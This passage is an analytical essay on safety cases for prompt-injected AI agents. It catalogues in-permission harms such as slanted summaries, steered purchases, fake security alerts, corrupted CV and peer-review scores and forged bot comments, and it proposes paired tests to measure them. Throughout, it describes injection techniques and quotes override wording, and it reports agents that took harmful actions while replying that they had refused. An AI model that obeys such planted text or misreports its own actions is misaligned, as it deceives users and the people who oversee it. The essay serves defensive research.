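# Harms that a hijacked AI agent causes within its granted permissions

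## What an assume-compromise argument covers and what it misses

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, which are ordinary software that can search the web, read an inbox, send a message or make a payment. The agent turns a plain-language request into a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can plant text in a web page, email or product review to change what the agent does or says. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, except that the scammer targets the AI and tries to get it to do something its user never asked for.

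An agent is hijacked when an attacker controls its choices and wording. A real prompt injection may give the attacker less control, but safety engineers assume the worst case so that their safeguards don't depend on how well a particular model resists. They rely instead on permission bounds, which are limits enforced outside the model on which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. For example, a payment tool might reject any sum above €200. Telling the agent in its instructions never to spend more than €200 doesn't count as a permission bound, because an attacker who controls the model can make it ignore that instruction.

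A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The writer of a safety case for an agent has to address prompt injection, either by arguing that the model will resist it or by assuming that the agent is hijacked and arguing that the resulting harm stays below a stated limit. The second approach is called an assume-compromise argument. The most harm a hijacked agent can do within its permissions is its blast radius. An assume-compromise argument works well for stolen files and unauthorised transfers, but badly or not at all when an agent keeps to every limit and still gives its user a false answer or picks the worse of two options it was free to pick.

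### Why designers take the hijack as given

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the reasoning for assuming compromise by comparing two kinds of attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by fixing the structure of the query before any user input goes in, so the database engine cannot treat the input as a command. They cannot separate the two in the same way for a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. David C therefore calls prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product or appliance can fully mitigate, and tells designers to consider the worst that could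 happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model, according to the paper.

Other official advice is similar, and most of it concerns what the agent can access. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK ask organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's summary of that document asks deployers to consider what would happen if somebody manipulated the agent, and to give it the least access it needs for the shortest time. In August, Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reported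 that the NCSC was urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

Developers now take a similar view. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and whose customers sometimes lie. The employer expects the worker to be fooled occasionally and uses a separate system to cap the refunds.

Another reason to assume that an agent will be hijacked is that detection can fail badly. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ by a single clause. In one email, the sender claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to reply; in the other, the sender only says that an automated reply would be fine. They gave all 8,400 emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for spotting injections,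 and computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen manipulative email above a randomly chosen neutral one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The older version scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59.

In that test, the classifiers received only the email, but whether a claimed authorisation is false depends on what the user actually authorised. A filter that reads only incoming text therefore lacks the information it would need. Neither email contained the "ignore all previous instructions" wording that such classifiers learn to catch, so the test doesn't show how well they detect cruder attacks. The same paper describes an automated attacker that keeps adjusting the claimed context. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant on which fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

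Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A safety case that depends on the single-attempt rate therefore doesn't hold against attackers who retry.

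### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, an assume-compromise argument has five steps.

1. The attacker controls the model, so every word it writes and every tool call it requests is the attacker's choice.
2. Software outside the model compares each requested call with the permission bounds and refuses the ones that break them. The attacker does not control this software.
3. The agent can therefore affect the world only through permitted calls.
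4. The worst sequence of permitted calls does no more than a certain amount of harm.
5. That amount is tolerable in the stated use.

An assume-compromise argument is attractive because step 1 is a concession, so it needs no evidence, such as benchmarks of model robustness. The burden of proof falls on step 2, which is a claim about ordinary software that engineers can test and partly prove.

The argument first goes wrong in step 3. Write *a* for the sequence of tool calls, *t* for the text that people end up reading (a reply to the user, or the body of a permitted message), and *h*(*a*, *t*) for the resulting harm. Step 2 confines *a* to a permitted set *P*. Taken literally, the blast radius is the largest value of *h*(*a*, *t*) over every *a* in *P* and every possible *t*. A designer can use a list of permissions to work out only the largest harm over *a*, as though *t* made no difference,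 but hardly any permission bound restricts *t*. Step 4 contains a smaller mistake, which is to treat a call as harmless because it is permitted. The designer permitted the call for legitimate uses, but an attacker will use it to do harm.

### What Bounded Agents measured

*Bounded Agents* (2026), by the independent researcher Muruaga, is a strong recent example of the argument. Muruaga puts a gateway between the model and its tools. The gateway holds a signed record of which resources the agent may reach, which types of action it may take, and which classes of data it may handle during the session. It also holds a list of forbidden combinations. For example, an agent may have permission both to read confidential files and to send external email, but the gateway blocks the email once the agent has read a confidential file. Muruaga calls this composition closure. He defines the blast radius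 as the set of resources that the agent may still reach and whose assigned impact scores fit within its remaining budget, and he proves that this set never grows when one agent hands work to another.

His test assumes that the agent is already compromised. In each run on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, he inserted the attacker's tool call immediately after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than waiting for an injection to fool the model. For InjecAgent, a second benchmark, he checked whether the gateway would block the attacker's call given the agent's earlier actions.

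| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, by domain | 0% |
| Data stealing (InjecAgent, 544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Deleting things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering bookings, calendars, scheduled payments (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent, 510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| A false or slanted answer to the user | not tested | not tested |

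Across 949 pairings of a user task with an injection, the gateway lowered the agent's completion rate on user tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright.

Muruaga presents the zeros as rates observed on synthetic benchmarks, not as worst-case limits. They depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When he removed a single pair, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks got through. The zeros also apply only to exfiltration. About 308 of the 510 direct-harm attacks got through, and each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. In AgentDojo's office tasks, 30% of the attacks that tried to plant a calendar event succeeded, mostly because the user's own task called for the same type of action and the gateway could not distinguish the two.

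Muruaga left out every injection task whose benchmark solution contains no attack tool call, because he had nothing to insert. That was reasonable for a test of a gateway, but the results could not include attacks that only change what the agent tells people. His stated non-goals also include preventing a compromised agent from making a poor choice within its authorised scope and declared task. In a safety case, his figures are good evidence for step 2 for certain kinds of harm, but they don't support step 3, and he does not claim that they do.

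### What the bounds leave open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before it reads anything untrusted, the assistant commits to two calls: read today's calendar, then write an email to John Doe's address. An injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or redirect the email, but it can rewrite the whole message. The boss may read that the user is free all afternoon, or has cancelled the client meeting, even though every check in the system has passed. The paper acknowledges this weakness and notes that it remains in a stricter design where the agent writes a whole program in advance.

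The NCSC's own example is similar. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Because the system is meant to approve CVs, no limit on its tools would stop the candidate, short of taking the decision away from the model.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, call attacks of this type content-only manipulation. The agent makes the right tool calls in the right order, but the attacker changes the content of those calls or of the final answer. In their plainest example, the agent follows the attacker's instruction to summarise a $500 invoice as $50. They observe that checking the names and order of tool calls cannot establish that the answer is correct.

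They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, resisted all 40 attacks drawn from AgentDojo's office tasks. They then had another model rewrite each attack so that it stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition and changed only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) worked. CaMeL, a design that keeps planning separate from untrusted data and enforces a policy on tool calls, cut the seven to one, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of the user's tasks. With a filter that uses a language model to strip out injected instructions, three attacks worked and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. With numbers this small, the difference between one and three means little. The 17.5% is also not a rate for false answers alone, since the category includes altered tool arguments such as a changed recipient or amount. The experiment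 does show that a model can resist all the standard attacks in a test and still be vulnerable to this type.

Designers of permission bounds mostly know about the problem and set it aside. In a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, say that controlling an agent's actions does not stop it from giving the user a misleading summary or passing on an instruction. They note that the CaMeL paper explicitly lists preventing such harms as a non-goal, and they expect the risk to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

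*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats a residual failure rate of a few per cent as acceptable for content quality but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep retrying. That seems a good reason to set manipulated answers aside when the result is a clumsy summary, but not when an accounts clerk pays $50 against a $500 invoice or a manager cancels a meeting because of the email. In those cases a person carries out the irreversible action, and the attacker can still retry by posting more reviews or sending more mail. How often people act on manipulated answers is an empirical question, and a safety case cannot assume that they never do.

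In-permission harm, then, is harm done through the agent's answers or its permitted choices, without breaking any permission bound.

### A shopping and email assistant

One example is an assistant that reads its user's inbox and shop pages, including reviews, and buys things. Its payment tool blocks any purchase above €200 and any delivery address other than the user's home. An attacker can reach the assistant by emailing the user or posting a review.

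The €200 cap applies to each purchase, so a safety case that gives the blast radius as €200 is wrong even about money. Ten purchases can come to €2,000, and without a limit on their number the total has no ceiling. Muruaga's gateway tracks budgets across a session for this reason, and in one of his tests it stopped a third transfer when the budget allowed two. Even with such a limit, an injected review can harm the user. If the user asks for decent headphones for the train, the review could get the assistant to buy a €190 pair when it would otherwise have chosen an €80 pair that suits the user better. The payment tool would process this as a valid order. The user would lose something, though less than €190 because the headphones do arrive, and how to measure that loss is a separate question.

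An attacker can also cause harm without making the assistant buy anything. Suppose the user's insurer emails to ask for payment by Friday. When the user asks whether anything in the inbox needs attention, an injected email makes the assistant say that the insurer has renewed the policy. No cap applies because the assistant hasn't called a payment tool, but if the user misses the deadline and loses cover, a burst pipe can cost many times €200.

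The breadth of the request matters in both cases. OpenAI advises users against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Asking for a particular model of headphones, rather than a good pair, leaves the agent fewer choices for an attacker to influence.

Three things are easy to confuse with in-permission harm. The simplest is a forbidden action. If the assistant places a €500 order, the permission bound has failed. The fault is in step 2, and the remedy is better enforcement.

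Honest marketing is harder to separate from an attack. A shop that calls its headphones the best choice for commuters is trying to influence the purchase, but a user who sends an assistant to read shop pages expects it to meet sales talk and weigh it. A review that tells AI assistants to recommend this pair and leave out its rivals is giving an instruction the user never authorised. Plenty of text falls between these two cases. Chang and colleagues argue that wording alone cannot show whether a sentence is an injection, because the same sentence can be an injection or legitimate depending on what the user asked for and on the system's policies. Their example is a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is part of the content if the user wanted a summary, but a command to follow if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.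 A safety case needs a written definition of what counts as an attack on the system in question. Without one, one tester will count a pushy product page as an attack and the next will count it as ordinary input.

An attacker can also mislead the assistant by planting false facts. Suppose the attacker posts fifty fake reviews claiming that the battery lasts sixty hours. The reviews contain no instructions, so an assistant that never obeys injected instructions could still believe them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a refund request that states that the department head has approved it, where all that matters is whether the statement is true. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which classifies agent failures, lists misinformation separately from injection. A filter can be almost unable to distinguish the two, and OpenAI concedes that detecting a well-made injection becomes the same problem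 as detecting a lie.

An attacker who dictates the assistant's answer and purchases can produce any result that fake reviews could have led to. So if an assume-compromise argument soundly limits the harm from a hijacked agent in any run, the same limit holds for an agent that has only believed a lie. But evidence that an agent resists hijacking does not show that it can spot false information. Training a model to disregard planted instructions does not make it doubt a false battery life, and a low rate of successful injections in testing is no evidence about what fifty fake reviews would do.

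## Listing the ways injected content can do harm without a forbidden action

An assume-compromise argument has to limit the harm a hijacked agent can do, and it can only cover harms that its author has listed. Designers usually build the list from the agent's tool permissions, because those are already written down. For harm within those permissions, it is better to start with the agent's exits, meaning every place where its words or choices leave the system and a person or another program acts on them. The procedure has three steps.

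1. List the exits. Include the reply to the user, every choice among permitted options, any free text inside a permitted call, anything the agent saves for later sessions, and any request for a human's approval.
2. For each exit, assume that the attacker writes whatever comes out of it, and work out what would serve the attacker best.
3. Name who acts on the result, what they would do, and who could lose what. The loser is often someone other than the user.

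Among the shopping and email assistant's permissions, only the one to place orders looks dangerous, so a list of harms based on permissions will focus on money. Injected content can do harm through what the assistant says about the inbox, which products it recommends and in what order, what it buys, and any links, phone numbers or bank details it repeats. Most of these reach the user through the chat reply, which is not a tool and is not listed among the permissions. The missed insurance payment is an example of harm done through the chat reply.

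The harms fall into six classes, though a single attack can belong to more than one.

### Slanted summaries and altered advice

A misleading summary does harm when somebody relies on it instead of opening the original. An attacker puts text into a page or an email, and when the user asks for a summary, the agent leaves out or softens a fact the user needs. The user may then miss a deadline or sign something they shouldn't. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

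Some site owners already plant instructions for how AI assistants should summarise their pages. Google found examples in a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published the results in April 2026. Google considers the example it gives benign because the owner only wanted the summary to include relevant context, but says the same kind of instruction could easily turn malicious if it added misinformation or sent the reader to another website.

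Altered advice works in a similar way, except that the user is choosing between options. The user asks the agent for the best supplier, the planted text causes the agent to move one name up the list or remove a rival, and the user picks from the altered list. The user gets a worse product, and an honest competitor loses the sale.

The best-documented example is a commercial practice that Microsoft described in February 2026 and calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the reader's AI assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores the instruction about the company in its long-term memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic,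 Microsoft found over 50 distinct prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All of them came from real businesses rather than criminals. Free tools such as the CiteMET software package make the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft says that the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it was no longer possible to reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many recommendations changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider, are hypothetical. A safety case can cite Microsoft's findings as evidence that ordinary companies will try this, but not as evidence of how often it works.

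The injected text arrives in the user's own input box, so a defence that trusts the user's instructions and distrusts web content would treat it as trusted.

Web pages contain more direct attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,257 pages with text meant to manipulate reputations, mostly by promoting a product or page, or by forcing a citation or positive review. One site repeated an instruction on 540 pages, telling AI systems to treat the site as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other.

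### Purchases steered within budget

An agent that makes purchases can harm the user before they see anything. Planted text can steer its choice between products that would all pass the payment check. The user then loses the difference in value between what arrived and what the agent would have bought without the planted text, as with the €190 headphones. A price cap also doesn't prevent the agent from buying from a seller who refuses returns, or starting a subscription whose first instalment is small.

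The motive for steering purchases is obvious, but the field evidence is weak. Khodayari and colleagues found raised rates of injected text on shopping sites, including some popular ones, but this doesn't show that the text was there to steer purchases. Microsoft's example of a finance chief is hypothetical, and in it a human signs the contract. A safety case should still include this class of harm, because each step is something that agents ordinarily do, but it should state that the evidence for real attacks is weak.

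### Answers that tell the user to click, call, pay or run something

Sometimes the attacker needs the user to do what the agent cannot. The shopping assistant cannot type the user's password into a fake login page, transfer €3,000 from a bank account or run a command on the user's laptop, but the user can. The harm is then limited by the user's permissions, which are nearly always wider than the agent's.

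*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, demonstrates the attack. The researchers edited a README, the description page of a software project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added instructions for ChatGPT to follow every summary with a notice about a new device on the user's account, including a link to click. They then opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a real summary followed by the fake notice. The link was clickable in the chat, and no label showed that it came from the README. The same trick worked on an ordinary web page.

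In another version, the notice contained a QR code. Someone who scans it opens the attacker's site on their phone, where their desktop browser's link checks cannot help. A third version put an image from an outside server into the answer. The chat page fetched the image automatically, which gave the server's operator the user's IP address, browser details and the time of reading. This leaked data without a tool call by the agent, and a list of the agent's tools wouldn't include the chat page.

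Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which the programme first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. According to a secondhand account in CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. Permiso provides screenshots but no success rate, and reports no victims. It sells security products and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but it describes the steps in enough detail for others to check.

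The same company had already done this with email. An attacker sends a message containing text that reads like instructions, and the recipient asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise it. The summary, shown in a Microsoft window, then contains wording shaped by the attacker. Permiso argues that the main risk is that people who have learned to doubt a strange email may still trust their own assistant's account of it.

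Both of Permiso's attacks were demonstrations. Khodayari and colleagues found a cruder version on the live web, where 359 pages on one host carried an instruction to send the user to another site.

### Corrupted scores in hiring, peer review and triage

When an agent scores or sorts things, the people harmed are often not its users. If hidden text in a CV moves an applicant into the ten a recruiter will interview, the candidate pushed down to eleventh loses an interview and will probably never know why.

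Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company where one of the researchers works. They looked for text that software can extract from the file but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white background or letters one point high.

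More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only data such as lists of skills or invented experience, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. They are closer to planted false facts than to a hijack, but an argument that assumes the agent is compromised covers both. The 1% is a rate of attempts, and some of those applicants may have gained nothing.

An author can hide instructions in a paper, hoping that a peer reviewer will paste it into a chatbot. If the review is more favorable as a result and the editor accepts the paper, it may take the place of a better one. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, followed up a report by Nikkei Asia and found 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where papers are usually posted before peer review. Ten contained a demand for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and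 two both. The other three contained a full outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

Eighteen is a lower bound, because authors can hide the text in the version they submit and delete it before posting the paper publicly. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't accept this, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't help the author, and all of the hidden instructions favoured the author.

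The crude prompts may have had little effect. Collu and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tried one of the hidden prompts in a simple test. The model ignored the request to leave out negatives, and it would have written a very positive review even without the prompt. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism, but also cites laboratory work in which injected text raised review scores considerably. A safety case shouldn't use the weak results as evidence that reviewing agents are safe, because the people who wrote these prompts had mostly copied the same few sentences from each other.

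On GitHub, agents increasingly triage bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), sorting them by type and urgency. Anyone with an account can submit either. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an agent receives. In one pull request to a Google project, the submitter had hidden an instruction for the triage agent to label the change as documentation. Maintainers may read documentation changes less carefully than code changes, so a false label could get bad code past them. In a report to a Microsoft Azure project, somebody had disguised an extra labelling instruction as part of the project's official triage rules.

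Sometimes software acts on the score without a person checking it first. Nakibly and Babo warn against letting an agent's verdict, such as "allow_triage=true", open a security gate by itself. The agent is permitted to output the verdict, but opening the gate may trigger an action that the agent had no permission to take. The list of exits therefore has to include whatever uses each score.

### Altered text in messages that the user authorised

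When an attacker rewrites the body of an authorised message, as in the email to John Doe, the recipient trusts it because it comes from the user's account. John Doe may call the client to apologise for a meeting that nobody cancelled, and his employee would get the blame.

The Google pull request contained an attempt at this too. Its hidden text instructed the agent to post a comment reading "Automated triage note: verified by ADK bot" before applying the false label, and not to mention the instructions. Commenting is an ordinary part of triage, but the word "verified" was false and would have appeared under the bot's name for every maintainer to see. The hidden text proves only that someone attempted the attack. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their collected attacks offline on five models, only one model carried out any of them, and it carried out 19%.

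The reader of a message may also be another agent. Nakibly and Babo found that many projects coordinate their own agents through hidden markers in public threads. In ten projects, 47 of these markers recorded that somebody had approved a change or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can type such a marker, including a hijacked agent whose only permission is to post comments.

### What a list of tool permissions leaves out

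| Class of harm | Exit | Who acts on it | Entry in a permission list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted or incomplete summary | Reply | User | None |
| Altered ranking or advice | Reply, saved memory | User | None, or "may save notes" |
| Purchase steered within budget | Choice of product | Payment software | "May buy, up to €200" |
| Instruction to click, call, pay or run something | Reply | User, with the user's own permissions | None |
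| Corrupted score | Score or label | Recruiter, editor, maintainer or program | "May write a score" |
| Altered text in an authorised message | Body of the message | Recipient or another agent | "May email John Doe" |

A list of the agent's permissions has no entry for summaries, advice or instructions to the user, because the agent needs no tool to produce them. It does have entries for purchases, scores and messages, but they show these actions as allowed, so a reviewer looking for dangerous permissions will skip them.

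An assistant that can only summarise web pages can still do harm. Permiso used only a summary to show a user a fake security alert. Reviewers also tend to rank agents by what they can do, which puts such an assistant last. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports the security company Forcepoint's view that the impact of these attacks grows with the AI's privileges, which is true of deleted files and stolen data.

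This list of ways to do harm can be tested against the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP, an open community of security specialists, released in December 2025 with input from over 100 contributors. The closest entry to in-permission harm is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which OWASP (2025) summarizes as confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes deception, emotional manipulation and made-up explanations under this entry. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, ASI09 is the only one of the ten entries in which the attacker targets the user's reasoning.

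The emphasis on approvals is useful because a designer can easily forget that a request for approval is also an exit. Many permission bounds have an exception for actions that a human approves. If the hijacked agent writes the explanation that the human reads, the attacker can use it to argue for lifting the bound. For example, the shopping assistant might tell the user that the only headphones in stock cost €240 and the offer ends tonight. If the user agrees, the order breaks no rule. Such a request belongs with the answers that tell the user to do something, but a case that relies on human approval should list it separately.

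ASI09 fits the other classes less well. A purchase within budget needs no approval, and the recruiter who reads a corrupted score isn't approving anything the agent proposed. Some of these harms fall under other OWASP entries, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines briefly. ASI02 covers the misuse of legitimate tools because of poisoned inputs, which would include a steered purchase. ASI06 covers poisoned memory, which would include Microsoft's buttons. A safety case that addresses only ASI09 will therefore miss some of the harm an agent can do within its permissions.

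### How often agents meet injected text

A safety case that estimates expected harm rather than the worst case also needs an exposure rate, which is how often the agent reads injected text. The published rates differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because the studies counted different things.

| Where | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public web (Khodayari and colleagues) | Pages with injected instructions, for any purpose | About 8 per million pages |
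| Public web (Khodayari and colleagues) | Pages with text meant to manipulate reputations | About 1 per million pages |
| GitHub (Nakibly and Babo) | Hidden text meant for AI, for any purpose | 16 per million items |
| GitHub (Nakibly and Babo) | Hidden attacks on someone else's agent | 1 per 3.3 million items |
| CVs (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden text, mostly without instructions | About 1 per 100 CVs |

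The first web figure comes from 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. Nakibly and Babo cite the same study for a rate of about 13 per million pages. That rate matches the total number of injections rather than the number of pages, and some of those injections came from two other search services with no comparable denominator. The rate for reputation manipulation also includes injections from those services, so it is only approximate.

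If the shopping assistant reads 20 pages for each purchase and 8 pages per million contain injected text, about one purchase in 6,000 would involve such a page. For reputation manipulation, at one page per million, it would be about one in 50,000. A recruiter's agent is much more likely to encounter hidden text. If 1% of applicants hide text and 200 people apply for a job, there is an 87% chance that at least one has done so, assuming that applicants act independently.

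The web figure could easily be wrong for a particular agent. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they missed unusual wording and call their result a lower bound. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. All 9,676 pages with injections were on just 285 hosts, so an agent that regularly visits one of those hosts will encounter far more injections than average. Attackers will also tailor where they post to the agents they want to reach, such as by choosing sites that shopping agents read.

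Other facts suggest that exposure is lower. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which are technical data sent along with a page, and an agent that reads only the page's text never receives them. Many of the rest were attempts to keep AI crawlers away or make them produce nonsense, which are more a nuisance than a danger to a shopper. Only 1.4% of the injections came from user comments and similar interactions, a category that would probably include planted reviews, although the sample provides little evidence about shops whose reviews are hard to crawl.

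The rates are also changing. Google scanned several editions of the archive and found a 32% relative increase in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, though the starting level was low and the injections showed little sophistication. On GitHub, the rate of hidden text meant for AI more than doubled in four months, mostly because projects were coordinating their own agents. An exposure rate in a safety case therefore needs a date and a plan for measuring it again.

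None of these studies gives a rate for email. Microsoft reports how many promotional prompts it found in email links, but not how many links it checked, and its search would have missed instructions in the body of a message. Whoever writes the safety case for the assistant that reads an inbox has to measure the rate on real mail or assume that the attacker will send the email, since sending one takes almost no effort.

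## Measuring how far an injection changes the agent's answer

The answer shift, which exposure rates don't measure, is the change in an agent's answer or choice between a clean run and the same run with injected content. A tester needs both runs because agents also make bad choices without an attacker. If the shopping assistant recommends the €190 headphones after reading a planted review, it might have recommended them anyway.

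### The paired test

1. Fix the user's request, the model version, the agent's instructions and everything the agent will read.
2. Make two copies of that content and add the injection to one of them.
3. Run the agent many times on each copy.
4. Score both sets of answers by the same rules, without knowing which copy produced which answer.
5. Subtract the clean result from the injected one.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in the injection and share a user task and an expected answer. Most of the pairs use injections that a browser agent had found on real sites. They also checked that each injection survived when they converted the page into the formats that agents read, such as plain text or a screenshot. Other testers should do the same, because an injection that never reaches the model will produce a shift of zero, which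 looks like a successful defence.

Both copies must contain the same facts. If the planted review tells the assistant to recommend the headphones and also falsely claims a sixty-hour battery, the assistant may have obeyed the instruction or believed the claim. To tell these apart, the tester needs a third copy with the claim but no instruction.

Repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If the assistant recommends the attacker's headphones in 12 of 100 clean runs and 61 of 100 injected runs, the shift is 49 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Even an injection that fails in all 100 runs could have a true success rate as high as 3%.

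### A measure for each kind of output

| Output | Answer shift | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Share of injected runs that recommend the attacker's option, minus the share of clean runs that do | How much worse that option is for the user |
| Ranked list | Average number of places the attacker's item moves up | How often it crosses a cut-off, such as tenth place for an interview |
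| Summary | For each fact the user needs, the share of injected runs that omit it, minus the share of clean runs that do | The largest shift for any single fact |
| Score | Average injected score minus average clean score | How often the score crosses a pass mark |

The tester should measure each shift relative to the direction the attacker wants. Otherwise the effects of an injection that promotes a product and one that demotes it can cancel out in the average.

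Averages can also make a serious change look small. If a recruiter interviews ten people, moving a candidate from fortieth place to thirtieth doesn't affect who gets an interview, but moving one from eleventh to tenth takes an interview from someone else. If an inbox summary should contain five facts and the injection always removes only the insurer's deadline, the average omission rate rises by just 20 percentage points, even though the user misses the payment.

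For summaries, the tester should write the list of needed facts before running the agent, because omissions are easy to miss.

Automatic text comparison is quicker but less useful. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) compares summaries of clean and injected versions of the same web page using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and SBERT, which estimates similarity of meaning. A long summary that loses one sentence about a deadline can score as very similar to the clean version, and higher than a harmless rewording. These scores can help a tester choose which pairs to read first, but they don't measure harm. The paper also uses manual inspection to decide whether each injection succeeded.

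### Why tool-call success rates miss these changes

Many agent benchmarks count an attack as successful when the agent performs an action it shouldn't. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates over 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. Its automated judges inspect the state of a service after each run, for example to see whether an unauthorised transaction has gone through.

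Checking the state of the simulated service is a good way to test permission bounds, but a slanted summary or an altered recommendation changes nothing in that state. A steered purchase leaves an order behind, but a check for unauthorised transactions will pass it. A tester could write a check for one particular pair of headphones, but would still need runs without an injection to know how often the agent buys that pair anyway.

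Reading only the replies causes the opposite mistake. In the DTap tests, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a reply refusing to do it. Scoring only the text would have counted these as failed attacks, so a test needs to score the actions and the text separately.

Detection tests can't replace a paired test either. In *BrowseSafe++*, some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

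### Summaries of security logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested a model that helps security staff read logs, which are records of events such as web requests and login attempts. An attacker writes part of these records just by attacking, because the logs include the usernames they try and the web addresses they request. The model had no tools, so the attacks could only change its answers.

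The researchers generated 200 log entries for each test condition. Of these, 120 recorded an attack, such as an SQL injection or an attempt to log in with stolen passwords, and 80 were harmless. The field names and types followed two public security datasets, but the contents were synthetic. The researchers added a prompt injection to one field of each malicious entry, chosen at random from the fields an attacker could control, and left the harmless entries unchanged.

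They tried four types of injection:

- A direct override told the model to ignore its previous instructions.
- A persona hijack claimed that a security administrator had already approved the entry.
- Context manipulation used a fake end-of-log marker followed by a forged verdict of "benign".
- An obfuscated payload made the instruction look like encoded text.

GPT-4o-mini had three tasks: classifying each entry, summarising it and recommending a response. The researchers repeated every combination with four defences, for a total of 48 conditions. The naive defence passed the log fields to the model as plain text, so it offered no real protection. The structured version put tags around each field and told the model that their contents were untrusted. The sanitised version also removed suspicious keywords. The constrained version kept the tags and warning and limited the output to fixed labels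 or templates.

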